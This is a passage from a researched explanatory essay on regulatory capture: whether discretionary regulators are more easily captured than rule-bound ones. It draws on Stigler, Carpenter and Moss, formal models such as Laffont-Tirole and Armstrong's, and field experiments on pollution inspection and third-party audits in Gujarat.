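# Are discretionary regulators easier to capture than rule-bound ones?

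## What capture and discretion mean, and why the claim is disputed

Regulatory capture happens when an industry uses its influence to steer regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Many people think capture is easier where officials have discretion to use their own judgment than where they must follow fixed rules. Others reply that industries shape the rules too. The dispute is decades old, and it matters again for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) because the companies that build these models know far more about them than governments do.

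In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss added two conditions so that "capture" would not cover every decision friendly to industry. The steering of regulation toward the industry's interests must be consistent or repeated, and the industry must have intended it and acted to bring it about. Capture can occur in the law itself as well as in how officials apply it, and it comes in degrees. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less valuable, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the regulation. Firms can also use their influence to get requirements or enforcement weakened, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture."

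Corruption overlaps with capture but differs from it. A corrupt official trades a decision for a private gain, such as a bribe. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, suspect that outright purchase is the exception in the United States and that unspoken deals, through campaign contributions or the prospect of a job, are more typical. Capture can also occur without any deal, when officials come to see the world as the industry does. An official who sells an exemption to one firm is corrupt but has not handed regulation over to the industry.

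Two episodes at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), both recounted in Dorit Rubinstein Reiss's *The Benefits of Capture* (2012), show how capture differs from honest error, though they would have looked much the same to a passenger. In 2007 it emerged that Southwest Airlines had many planes in breach of a safety directive, some of them with fatigue cracks. An FAA inspector had apparently warned of the cracks as early as 2003, but a colleague with close ties to the airline's management took no action, and FAA staff tipped off the airline about coming inspections. In April 2011 a section of fuselage tore open on another Southwest plane in flight. Accident investigators found no sign of missed inspections in that case. The FAA, the airline and the manufacturer had all believed that this part of the plane could not fail in that way.

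Legitimate industry input is hard to separate from capture. Since 1975 the FAA has waived penalties for airlines and their staff when they report safety problems, and by one estimate the programmes have produced about 900,000 reports. A cynic would call this a licence to break the rules. Reiss thinks that capture and collaboration differ only in degree or in their outcomes. Carpenter and Moss's definition separates them more firmly, at least in principle, because it counts the waiver as capture only if it moves safety policy away from the public interest. Fatal accidents on commercial airlines have fallen steeply since the 1960s, so there is little sign that it did, though Reiss does not claim that the reports caused the fall.

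### Stigler's thesis and the standard of proof

The modern argument starts with the Chicago economist George Stigler, who proposed in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly the industry's benefit. Economists had mostly treated regulation as a remedy for failing markets. Stigler argued that an industry can use the state's power to compel people for its own gain. A cash subsidy attracts new firms that will share it, so an industry with political power will usually prefer limits on new competitors. Voters do not stop this because each of them loses only a little and would have to spend time finding out how. The industry gains a great deal, and gives politicians votes and resources in return.

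Stigler's main evidence came from the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks competed with them on short hauls. Stigler predicted higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear, and where the roads were good. The three factors together accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Only the railroad factor is clear evidence of an industry shielding itself from a rival, because a legislature concerned only with the public good would also allow heavier trucks on better roads. A second test, on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and veterinarians, gave results that Stigler called "not robust".

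Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in the 1971 article. In ProMarket, Coglianese credits Stigler with a more realistic account than the public-interest theory that prevailed at the time, because business does have great influence over regulation. But he adds that political scientists and historians had described much the same thing years before, and that Stigler overclaimed. The words "as a rule" suggest a law without exceptions, and the article treats regulators as either subservient to business or untouched by it. The thesis was also weakened within about a decade, when the United States dismantled much of its control over entry and prices in trucking and airlines, controls that incumbent firms had supposedly secured for themselves.

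Stigler had also recommended working backwards, from who gains by a regulation to what its makers intended. Carpenter and Moss reject this, because every regulation makes somebody better off and a search for winners will therefore always succeed. Their own standard of proof has three parts. Anyone who alleges capture should:

- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
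- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry;
- show that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Most accusations fail on the third part. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later scholars read the refusal as a favour to existing stations. Moss re-examined the record with a co-author, and Moss and Carpenter put the evidence for capture in the episode at "essentially zero". Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

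### Discretion, rules and the four stages of regulation

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose between outcomes when the law does not dictate one. A rule removes that freedom by fixing in advance the conditions that determine the decision, and a rule-bound regulator makes its decisions mostly by such rules. Regulators work in four stages, however, and a regulator such as a city health department that oversees restaurants could have wide discretion at one stage and little at another.

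| Stage | Rule-bound | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|
| Writing requirements | The city's law sets a maximum temperature for stored meat | The law asks for "safe" storage and the department decides what that means |
| Inspecting firms | A lottery picks the kitchens and a checklist covers what to examine | Inspectors choose where to go and how closely to look |
| Deciding cases | Every kitchen that scores 80 points gets a licence | An official grants a licence if satisfied that the owner is fit to hold one |
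| Punishing breaches | Every breach of a given kind brings the same fine | The inspector may warn, fine, close the kitchen or let the matter pass |

Real agencies mix rules and discretion. A health department may set an exact temperature limit and an exact score for a licence, but let each inspector decide whether to respond to a warm refrigerator with a fine or advice. "Discretionary" and "rule-bound" therefore describe stages of an agency's work better than whole agencies. In the Southwest case of 2007, the FAA's directive was binding, and officials favoured the airline later, when they had to decide whether to act on what an inspector had seen.

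Detailed rules can even widen discretion in enforcement. The legal scholar Ronald Cass, in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Capture in Enforcement*, counts more than 20,000 pages of federal statutes and nearly 180,000 pages of agency rules in the United States. Officials can't enforce all of them, so they have to choose targets, and the more rules there are, the more people and firms they can choose from.

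### The case for binding rules

The fullest argument against letting agencies use their own judgment came from the political scientist Theodore Lowi, in *The End of Liberalism* (first edition 1969, anniversary edition 2009). As Peter Levine explains it in *on government versus governance, or the rule of law versus pragmatism*, Congress passes a law that nobody could object to, such as one telling an agency to secure "just and reasonable" electricity rates, and takes the credit. The agency must then make the hard choices that Congress avoided. Its officials have no mandate from voters and cannot determine scientifically what counts as just, so they settle the matter by bargaining with organised groups. These groups have the most influence at this stage because they can pay people to read every notice, file comments and appeal decisions, whereas ordinary citizens carry more weight in Congress.

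Lowi's remedy was binding law. James Q. Wilson's essay *Juridical Democracy versus American Democracy* (1990) quotes Lowi's proposal that the Supreme Court strike down any delegation of power to an agency without "clear standards of implementation". Lowi also wanted agencies to write clear general rules of their own, so that Congress could see and overrule them.

A simpler argument for the same conclusion is that an industry has no reason to court an official who cannot grant favours. Formal models of capture make this idea precise. Broken rules are also easier to spot than bad judgments, as the economist Luigi Zingales argued about banking in Chicago Booth Review's *Who Will Regulate the Regulators* (2021). The old Glass-Steagall law separated commercial from investment banking. The later Volcker Rule let banks trade for customers but not for themselves. Telling the two apart depends on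 the trader's intent, so Zingales thinks the rule is close to unenforceable. He would accept a cruder rule and some lost efficiency if outsiders could monitor compliance. His argument supports simple rules, but not long ones.

The favourite example of those who support binding rules is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline business. Stigler noted in 1971 that the board had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Donald Baker, a Justice Department official, told a Senate hearing in 1975 that "the fault lies with the discretion the agency has" and that agencies generally used such discretion to favour the firms they regulated. Carpenter and Moss consider this perhaps the best-supported American case of capture, but they find that proof of the industry's part in it "remains elusive".

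### The case for judgment

Defenders of discretion argue that an industry can influence the rules themselves. When a lobbyist wins a clause in a statute, even an honest official must apply it to every case it covers. Stigler's own evidence supports them. As Carpenter and Moss note, truck weight limits and occupational licences came mostly from legislatures rather than from agencies using delegated powers. A fixed weight limit leaves an official almost nothing to decide, yet railroads used such limits against truckers. Carpenter and Moss add that once an industry has tilted a statute in its favour, it is very hard for other forces to pull the agency's work back towards the public interest.

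Rules can favour large firms even when they do some good. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, gives the example of the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make American banks safer but imposed costs that drove many smaller banks out. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is capture only if the large banks worked to bring it about, though it does give large firms a reason to like expensive rules.

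Rules also become outdated. Levine contrasts Lowi with the legal scholars Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel, who argue that national affairs are too complex and changeable for fixed law, and that a law general enough to last is vague enough for interested parties to interpret as they please. If they are right, Lowi's binding statute either fits badly or still leaves room for discretion. Firms under a fixed rule also know exactly what they must do and, by omission, what they need not. A restaurant that knows the inspection checklist can clean only what is on it, whereas an inspector with some discretion can also open a cupboard the checklist leaves out.

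The FAA's response to the 2011 Southwest accident is a fair example of a regulator using judgment well. The existing requirements did not cover the part that failed, and the FAA quickly issued an emergency directive ordering detailed inspections of certain models once they had flown 30,000 cycles, and every 500 cycles after that. An agency that had to wait for a new statute could hardly have acted so fast. Reiss also cites the "Good Inspector" that Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan described in 1982, who is flexible with well-meaning firms and tough when necessary. The argument depends on such inspectors being common and on their keeping that balance after years of dealing with the same firms.

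### Why the evidence is hard to read

Capture seldom leaves a direct record. The most quoted document in the field is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older such a body gets, the more it will take the railroads' view. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, not what the commission did.

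Researchers tend to look for capture in outcomes, especially leniency. But regulators are lenient for many reasons. Cass lists tight budgets, poor odds of winning and competing cases. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, adds that the public interest and the industry's interest may coincide on some points. In technical fields, a well-meaning regulator may have to rely on firms for information, and its decisions will then lean towards industry even though firms have not won it over. Moss and Carpenter warn that this can look the same as collusion from outside but needs a quite different remedy.

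Strict enforcement doesn't prove that a regulator is independent, because enforcing a rule can itself be a favour to established firms. Zingales describes a Chilean start-up that matched lenders with borrowers and was soon criminally indicted for taking deposits without a guarantee. The founder came to understand that lawyers for the established banks had pushed the bank superintendent to enforce the law.

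The standard researchers use to identify capture can determine their answer before they collect any data. In a separate article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested that researchers might take the public interest to be whatever Congress has written into law, and call it capture when special interests pull policy away from that. This definition is practical and keeps researchers from substituting their own politics. But it cannot detect capture of the statute itself. It would not count an official as captured for faithfully applying a law drafted by lobbyists, but it might count one who bends that law for the public's sake. Studies that measure departures from the rules will find capture mainly where officials have room to depart from them.

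Finally, legislatures do not grant discretion at random. They may grant more of it in technical fields, where firms hold the information and would have the advantage under any system, and this would make discretion look worse than it is. They may also impose strict rules on agencies they already distrust, which would make rules look worse than they are. Sometimes lawmakers themselves push an agency to favor industry. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, became a well-known example of capture after its staff took gifts from oil companies. But Christopher Carrigan, whose research Moss and Carpenter cite, found that much of the pro-industry pressure on the agency had come from voters and elected legislators, who gave it aims that it could not easily reconcile.

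## What formal models predict

Economists have modelled mathematically the idea that an industry courts only officials who can do it favours. In these deliberately simple models, they specify what each party knows and wants, then work out how the parties will behave and which arrangement would then serve the public best. Whether rules or discretion comes out better depends on the assumptions, so it is useful to identify which assumption produces the result.

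### Paying for silence

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, final version 1991), Laffont and Tirole set out what became the standard model of capture. The model has three levels: a monopoly firm, such as a city's electricity supplier; an agency that studies the firm; and a legislature, which they call Congress, that sets the firm's terms and pays the agency.

The firm's technology is either efficient or inefficient, and the firm knows which. The legislature sees only the final cost, which may be low because the technology is good or because the managers worked hard to cut waste. An efficient firm can therefore pretend to be inefficient and meet the easier cost target with little effort. Economists call this gain an information rent.

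Suppose a year's supply of electricity costs $100 million with the inefficient technology and $80 million with the efficient one. The city cannot do without electricity, so the legislature pays a flat $100 million, and an efficient firm keeps $20 million. That profit matters to the public because it comes from taxes, which distort the economy. Laffont and Tirole cite estimates that each dollar raised in the United States imposes about 30 cents of extra cost.

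The agency's officials have some chance of finding proof of the firm's technology. They cannot forge proof, but they can hide it and report that they found nothing. An inefficient firm loses nothing if the truth comes out, but an efficient firm loses its $20 million, so it will pay officials up to that much to hide the proof. The payment need not be cash. *Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of that year's economics prize, uses "bribe" for any favour, including a lucrative job.

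Favours are an inefficient way to pay officials, because an official may value a dinner or a job offer at less than it costs the firm, and an outright bribe can bring prosecution. If the firm must spend $1.25 to give officials $1 of value, the most it will spend, $20 million, is worth only $16 million to them. The legislature can match this by promising the agency a $16 million bonus whenever it proves that the firm is efficient. The agency then gains nothing by staying silent, but taxpayers must fund the bonus.

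The legislature can also reduce what an efficient firm gains by hiding its efficiency. Suppose the contract makes the firm return 60 cents of every dollar by which its costs fall below $100 million. An efficient firm that escapes detection now keeps $8 million instead of $20 million, and a bonus of $6.4 million is enough to keep the agency honest. But managers have less reason to cut costs when the firm keeps only 40 cents of each dollar saved. Economists call a contract "high-powered" when the firm keeps most of its savings and "low-powered" when the government covers most of its costs. A legislature would choose somewhat low-powered contracts even if every official were honest, to avoid overpaying efficient firms. Laffont and Tirole's central result is that the threat of capture leads it to choose even lower-powered ones. In the full model, the change affects only a firm that presents itself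 as inefficient when the agency has reported nothing.

No bribes change hands in this model, because the legislature can always outbid the firm at lower cost. The damage is higher bonuses and weaker incentives. Laffont and Tirole compare visible collusion to the tip of an iceberg, with the rules and policies meant to prevent it as the larger part below the water. A researcher who finds a wasteful utility and no sign of bribery therefore cannot conclude that capture played no part, or that the regulation was badly designed.

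Laffont and Tirole measure discretion by how strongly the final decision responds to the agency's report. This is narrower than an official's general freedom to choose, but it captures what an official has to sell. To remove discretion entirely, the legislature could offer a flat $80 million and go without the service if the firm refused. An efficient firm would accept and earn no rent, and nobody would have a reason to buy the agency's report because it would change nothing. But if the technology turned out to be inefficient, the city would lose a supply that might be worth far more than $100 million. Laffont and Tirole find that this policy, an extreme form of binding rule, becomes more attractive as interest groups get better at influencing the agency.

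Pressure from opposing groups does not necessarily cancel out. If the firm's output causes pollution and the neighbours organise, both may want the agency to hide information from the legislature. The firm wants to keep its rent, and the neighbours want lower output, which a poorly informed legislature chooses. Consumers want more output, so they gain nothing from an agency that hides information. In this model, the groups that influence the agency are those that benefit when the legislature is uninformed.

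### Regulators of dangerous activities

Officials can favour industry without having made a deal with it. *How much discretion for risk regulators?* (Hiriart and Martimort, 2012) models firms whose activities can injure outsiders and whose precautions nobody can verify. The agency knows more than the legislature about how much harm an accident would do, but it prefers policies too friendly to industry. They conclude that the agency should have full discretion when the firm is solvent, and partial discretion otherwise.

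The economics of liability suggests why a firm's solvency matters. A company that can pay for all the damage it might cause has a strong reason to be careful, because the penalty can be as large as the harm. This leaves a sympathetic agency little room to be generous. A company that an accident would bankrupt would not pay the full bill, so regulators must encourage care partly by offering better terms. A pro-industry agency is likely to make those terms too generous. The same agency, with the same sympathies, therefore deserves more discretion with a rich firm than with a poor one.

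Another remedy is to divide monitoring between separate bodies without reducing each official's discretion. *The public management of risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2009) compares one body that monitors a firm both before and after accidents with two bodies that split those tasks. When officials are corruptible, separation helps prevent capture and makes an investigation after an accident more likely.

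### Why older agencies may need more rules

No court will enforce a promise to reward a lenient official, so such promises rest on trust. *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) models capture as growing out of repeated dealings between an agency and an interest group. In the model, institutions limit the group's influence, and the long-run result depends on how much each party cares about the future. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) describes Martimort's aim as explaining why regulation becomes less efficient over time.

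Together with Laffont and Tirole's argument, this gives a reason for agencies to become more rule-bound with age. A new agency's officials have no history with the firms, so a secret bargain between them is risky, and the legislature can let a great deal depend on the officials' reports. As officials and firms come to trust each other, bargains become easier to keep, and the legislature protects itself by letting less depend on the reports. Olney, the railroad lawyer, saw an opportunity for the railroads because he expected an ageing commission to side with them. On this account the commission might also become more rule-bound, because the legislature sees the same tendency as a danger.

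In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, the firm lasts indefinitely but each official serves only briefly, so officials need some evidence that the firm rewards leniency. Hiring a lenient official publicly gives later officials that evidence without anyone making an explicit offer, whereas a bribe has to stay secret. This implicit promise is credible only if the firm deals with the agency often enough, or is patient enough, to care about its reputation.

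### Fixed rules, full discretion and floors

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the legislature can pay officials according to what they report. Many governments do not tie pay to decisions and control officials only by limiting what they may choose. *Delegation and Discretion* (Armstrong 1995), which builds on work by the economist Bengt Holmström, compares this to a speed limit. A driver knows the weather, the traffic and the car better than the government, and a careful driver would use that knowledge well. A limit holds back reckless drivers, but it also slows safe ones on an empty road. Armstrong shows that the more reliable the official, the wider the permitted range should be.

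An example with simple numbers shows what is at stake. A regulator decides how strictly to treat each of many chemical plants. The right strictness for a plant can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator sees the right value but always chooses a strictness that is too low by an amount b. The legislature cannot see the right value, and the cost of a mistake is the square of its size, so a mistake twice as large costs four times as much. The legislature has three options:

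- Full discretion. The regulator is wrong by b every time, so the average cost is b².
- A fixed rule. The best single value is 1/2, which is too strict for some plants and too lax for others. The average cost is 1/12, or 0.083, whatever the regulator's leanings.
- A floor, meaning a minimum requirement that the regulator may exceed but not waive. The best floor is at b, and the average cost is b² − (4/3)b³.

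The best floor is b. With a floor at f, the regulator chooses f for every plant whose right value is below f + b. These plants have an average right value of (f + b)/2, and the floor fits them best when it equals that average, which happens when f = b. For plants above f + b, the floor does not constrain the regulator, who remains too lax by b. The formula holds for b up to 1/2, where the floor applies to every plant and becomes the fixed rule.

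| Average cost of mistakes | Regulator too lax by 0.2 | Regulator too lax by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Fixed rule at 1/2 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Discretion above a floor at b | 0.029 | 0.075 |
| Fixed rule after lobbying lowers it by 0.3 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| Floor after lobbying lowers it by 0.3 | 0.038 | 0.102 |

With a clean legislature, full discretion does better than a fixed rule if the regulator is only mildly sympathetic (b below about 0.29) and worse if the regulator is more sympathetic than that. The floor does better than both in each case, because it prevents the worst leniency and still lets the regulator be strict where strictness is right.

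Lobbying changes the ranking. If the industry moves the fixed rule by c, the loss rises to 1/12 + c². With c at 0.3 this is 0.173, and even the regulator who is too lax by 0.4 produces a smaller loss with full discretion. Lobbying does less damage to a floor. However far the industry lowers it, the loss never exceeds that of full discretion, because a floor that is too low no longer constrains the regulator.

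These sums treat b as a fixed trait of the regulator, which makes discretion look better than it should. Armstrong says that fixed tastes are the opposite extreme from capture, where outside pressure changes what officials do. If firms work harder on officials who have more to give, b will grow with discretion. Suppose a regulator is too lax by 0.2 under a floor, and the attention that comes with full discretion raises this to 0.4. Removing the floor then raises the loss from 0.029 to 0.160, whereas holding b at 0.2 would give only 0.040. The same reasoning applies to c, because firms gain more from lobbying over a rule that settles every case than over one that settles a few. The dispute is mainly about whether b or c grows faster, which algebra cannot determine.

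A legislature can also use discretion as a reward. *Supervising Financial Regulators* (2016), a Bank of Canada working paper, considers local regulators who understand their own economies but do not bear the full cost when banks fail. In its model, regulators who allow less lending now receive more freedom to allow lending later, and rewarding them works better than punishing them.

### Rules for honest regulators

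Some arguments for rules do not depend on capture. In *Rule versus Discretion*, Montagnes and Wolton (2017) model a firm that must decide whether to invest in a new market before anybody knows how harmful the product will be. An honest regulator with discretion will wait to learn the harm, then set the right requirement. But the regulator cannot impose less than nothing on a nearly harmless product to make up for the strict requirements it would impose on a dangerous one. A legislature can get more firms to invest by fixing a moderate requirement in advance, below the average of what the regulator would impose. Montagnes and Wolton find that when investment is likely to be expensive, this rule can beat discretion even if the regulator wants exactly what the legislature wants.

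Whether a rule encourages more investment than discretion depends on the kind of uncertainty firms face. If firms are sure they will be regulated and doubt only how strictly, discretion can encourage more investment as well as fit the facts better. Where a rule does outperform an honest regulator, a sufficiently pro-business regulator generally outperforms the rule. This regulator imposes nothing on a harmless product and is too lenient with a dangerous one, though less so than the rule. Firms will trust the arrangement only if the legislature cannot replace the regulator after they invest, which Montagnes and Wolton see as a reason for civil service protection. A legislature may therefore choose a pro-business regulator on purpose.

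In banking, even an honest regulator may be too lenient once a bank is in trouble. Freixas and Parigi (2009), in *Rules vs. discretion in times of financial innovation*, modelled an unbiased regulator facing a bank that is short of capital. Injecting public money may then be the best choice for everyone, but bankers who expect it have less reason to avoid the shortfall. Mandatory limits on what a weak bank may invest in remove the temptation, and Freixas and Parigi find them better than discretion when public money is costly and bankers respond strongly to incentives. Their model supports the approach of a 1991 US law that restricts banks more tightly as their capital falls. The law was meant to prevent forbearance, a regulator's choice not to act against a firm when it could.

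A fixed rule, however, can use only facts that outsiders can check. *Regulation, Supervision, and Bank Risk-Taking* (Repullo, 2025) models a supervisor who gathers unverifiable information about a bank's future solvency and may close the bank early because of it. In the model, this supervision reduces the bank's incentive to take excessive risks.

### Capture by sophistication

Regulators may also give way because they do not understand a firm's arguments and are afraid to admit it. *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013) models this idea and takes its title phrase from the economist Martin Hellwig. A bank is either good or bad, and the regulator wants to tighten regulation only for a bad one. The bank can search for arguments against tightening. Each search costs money, and the bank discards any argument for tightening that it finds. Good banks find arguments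 against tightening more often.

In the paper's numerical example, the regulator starts with a 50 percent probability that the bank is good and will hold back only if that probability reaches 60 percent. A search turns up a favourable argument 80 percent of the time for a good bank and 20 percent for a bad one. If the regulator accepted any favourable argument, the probability would rise only to about 52 percent, because nearly every bad bank would search until it found one. So the regulator accepts only arguments above a certain level of complexity. These are rarer, so a good bank needs about five searches on average and a bad bank about nineteen, and roughly a third of the bad banks decide that searching isn't worthwhile. An argument that meets the standard then raises the probability to 60 percent, just enough for the regulator to hold back.

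A less able regulator has to apply the same standard as a more able one but cannot follow many of the arguments that meet it. Admitting this would reveal the regulator's lack of ability and lower their future salary, so they approve the bank. The more sophisticated the bank, the higher the standard must be, and the more arguments the weaker regulator cannot follow. Bad banks therefore escape regulation even though they have offered no favours and the regulator feels no sympathy for them. Training might solve this problem, but a ban on gifts would not.

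Fear for their reputations can make regulators lenient in a simpler way. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* describes a model in which firms complain about tough decisions and stay quiet about generous ones. Less able regulators, who know that their information is poor, are then generous to avoid complaints. A fixed rule would help here, because regulators who have no choice have less to fear from a complaint.

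It is less clear whether rules prevent capture by sophistication. Hakenes and Schnabel suggest simpler regulation, such as capital requirements that do not depend on estimates of risk, along with smaller gaps in skills and pay between banks and regulators, and protection for regulators' careers. A simple ratio leaves a banker little to argue about when an official applies it, but banks can still argue over the rule while it is being written. Until the 1990s the Basel Accord, the international agreement on bank capital, relied on rigid ratios. The banking lobby argued, with some truth, that these had fallen behind modern risk management. A 1996 amendment let banks use their own models for market risk, and Basel II later did the same for credit risk. Some banks ended up with capital of as little as 2 percent of their unweighted assets. The new requirements were still rules, but they were complex,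 and banks have since learned to game them.

Moving the argument to the rule-writing stage lets academics and rival firms examine a published draft, and lets a confused official ask for help without looking incompetent in front of a bank. But a mistake in the rule applies to every bank and lasts until the next revision. Simple rules therefore protect weak regulators only while rule-writers resist requests for refinements, many of which will sound reasonable.

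### Predictions and limits

The models make several predictions that researchers can test:

- Discretion should do the most harm where a firm has a lot to lose from an honest decision and can easily reward officials.
- Greater freedom should improve results where officials share the legislature's aims and cases differ widely. In the delegation example, doubling the range of right answers quadruples the cost of a fixed rule and leaves the cost of full discretion unchanged.
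- Where officials lean in a known direction, a floor should do better than either a fixed rule or full discretion.
- Leniency should increase with the gap in expertise between firms and officials, even if no official has received a favour or wants a job in the industry.
- Legislatures that watch for capture should bind agencies most tightly where industry influence is strongest.

The last prediction makes the others harder to test, because legislatures that behave this way do not grant discretion at random. Tests need a change in discretion that is unrelated to the industry's strength.

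Laffont and Tirole also assume a benevolent legislature, which they admit is an oversimplification. In their model, limits on such a legislature can only do harm, so the model cannot explain laws in which a legislature limits its own power. The model also assumes that the legislature is not captured when it writes the rules, which is half of what someone citing it as proof that rules are safer would need to show. The delegation example does allow for lobbying, but its answer depends on the values of b and c, which are invented.

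The models also offer many explanations for the same behaviour. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed models of revolving doors, lobbying with information and coercive pressure alongside three-level models. A lenient decision could result from any of these mechanisms, from confusion, or from a deliberate policy of encouraging investment. Montagnes and Wolton conclude that anyone who wants to measure what firms gain by lobbying must first estimate how lenient the regulation would have been without it.

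## Field experiments on inspectors, auditors and purchasing officers

In the models, the value of discretion depends on how far officials lean towards industry and how much they know that a fixed rule would leave out. Three field experiments in South Asia offer evidence on both. In each, researchers worked with a government and used a lottery to change who made a decision, or who hired and paid the decision-maker. Two took place among polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, and the third involved officials who buy supplies for the government of Punjab, in Pakistan.

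### Inspections by lottery

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board oversees about 20,000 industrial plants. Pande and Ryan's lecture *Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2023) explains that states may tighten the national pollution limits the board enforces but not relax them. The board has much more freedom in how it enforces the limits. It can order a plant to close, disconnect its water or electricity, or make it install equipment. But it has too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as it should, and in 2008 about 40 percent of the plants in the study described below received fewer inspections than the prescribed minimum.

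In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested what would happen if the board met that minimum but lost its say over where the extra inspectors went. They randomly chose half of 960 high-polluting plants for additional inspections. According to a summary by the research network J-PAL, each of these plants received a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter. Teams of recently retired board staff made these visits, in addition to those the board chose. Inspections of these plants roughly doubled, from about two a year to four.

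The extra inspections improved compliance only slightly. Duflo and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) reports that about 61 percent of pollution readings at comparison plants were within the limit at the end of the study. The inspections raised that share by 3.7 percentage points, a gain barely distinguishable from chance. When the researchers counted readings below five times the limit, the gain almost disappeared. The inspections seem to have moved some plants from just above the limit to just below it, while the worst polluters carried on as before. A letter reminding plants of their legal duties had no measurable effect.

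The records show that the board treated the extra reports from the lottery like any others, and the officials who decided on penalties did not know which were which. Plants in the lottery group received more citations but, as Duflo and colleagues note in describing their replication data, no more penalties. The board often penalises extreme violators, and the random visits found fewer of these than the board's own visits did.

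Penalties also come several steps after an inspection. At one plant, an inspection in September 2008 led to a closure order in January 2009. The plant installed abatement equipment sixteen days later, but after two more inspections the board ordered it to close again in May. The plant then changed its production process, and the board lifted the order in June.

### Where the threefold figure comes from

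The experiment alone could not show how well the board chose plants to inspect. Plants in the lottery group received more inspections, but these were less carefully targeted, so the weak result could mean that inspections do little or that these inspections went to the wrong plants. To separate the two explanations, Duflo and colleagues built a structural model, a formal model whose unknown quantities researchers estimate from data. They can then use the model to simulate policies that nobody has tried.

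In the model, the board divides a limited number of inspections among plants, using what it knows about their pollution. Each plant then runs its abatement equipment if the upkeep costs less than the penalties it expects to avoid. When inspectors find a violation, the board may warn the plant, inspect it again or order it to close, until the board drops the case. If upkeep costs $2,000 a year and running the equipment cuts the expected penalty from each inspection by $800, the plant will run it only if it expects at least three inspections a year.

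The board's dated letters and orders show which penalties tend to follow a given reading. Because a lottery decided which plants received more inspections, the experiment shows how plants respond to them. To estimate what the board knows, the researchers looked at plants that polluted more than their location and other recorded characteristics would suggest. If the board inspects these plants more often, its officials must have some way of identifying them.

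On these estimates, running the equipment cuts a plant's pollution by about half. Persuading a plant at eight times the limit to run it therefore removes eight times as much pollution as persuading a plant at the limit. The board concentrates its visits on the plants it expects to be dirtiest, which may receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants receive fewer than one. In the simulations, inspections that the board assigned produced three times as much abatement as the same number assigned at random.

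The board achieved this with poor information. Much of the variation in pollution remains after the model accounts for a plant's region, its place in the experiments and whether it runs its equipment, and the estimates in the supplement imply that the board can see less than 2 percent of what remains. In the simulations, a regulator that knows so little does best by focusing heavily on the few plants it has reason to suspect.

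Even so, officials seem to have known things that were not in their files. The researchers measured pollution in a final survey and did not give the readings to the board. Among plants outside the lottery group, those above five times the limit received about 0.67 more inspections over the following year than those within the limit, after adjusting for the board's own recent readings. The average plant received 1.4 inspections. The margin of error is wide, but the result suggests that a formula using only the board's records would have missed some of the worst polluters.

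The threefold figure compares the board's judgment with choosing plants at random, which is a very crude rule. A rule that sent inspectors wherever the last reading was high might have come much closer to the board's results. The model also assumes that the board wants to cut pollution as much as its budget allows, so it cannot be used to test whether industry has captured the board. The pattern of visits is evidence against one kind of capture, because a board that wanted to shield the worst polluters would avoid inspecting them. But inspectors looking for bribes would also favour the dirtiest plants, which have the most to fear, and the model treats any bribes as part of what an inspection costs a plant.

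The board's use of its discretion over penalties is harder to defend. Calculations from the supplement show that, at any given step, the board let the matter drop about 85 percent of the time when the latest reading was within the limit and about 70 percent of the time when it was more than five times the limit. Sympathy for industry could explain this leniency, but so could a shortage of staff or a reluctance to close a factory. The lottery changed nothing at this stage, so the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

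### Auditors whom the polluter pays

The board also receives reports from private auditors, over whom the plants had clear influence. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, responding to the perceived failure of inspections, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this system and then tried an alternative in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*.

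On paper, the auditors had to follow strict rules. They worked in teams of four, held relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit no more than fifteen plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors measured a set list of pollutants and reported the results in a standard format. Plants that broke the rules risked closure, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports risked losing their certification.

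Auditors and plants both said that a plant could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $210 to $320 at the time). Among plants that reported paying anything, the average was about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors with good reputations told the researchers that they had scaled back or closed their auditing businesses because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit. The board believed the reports were too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

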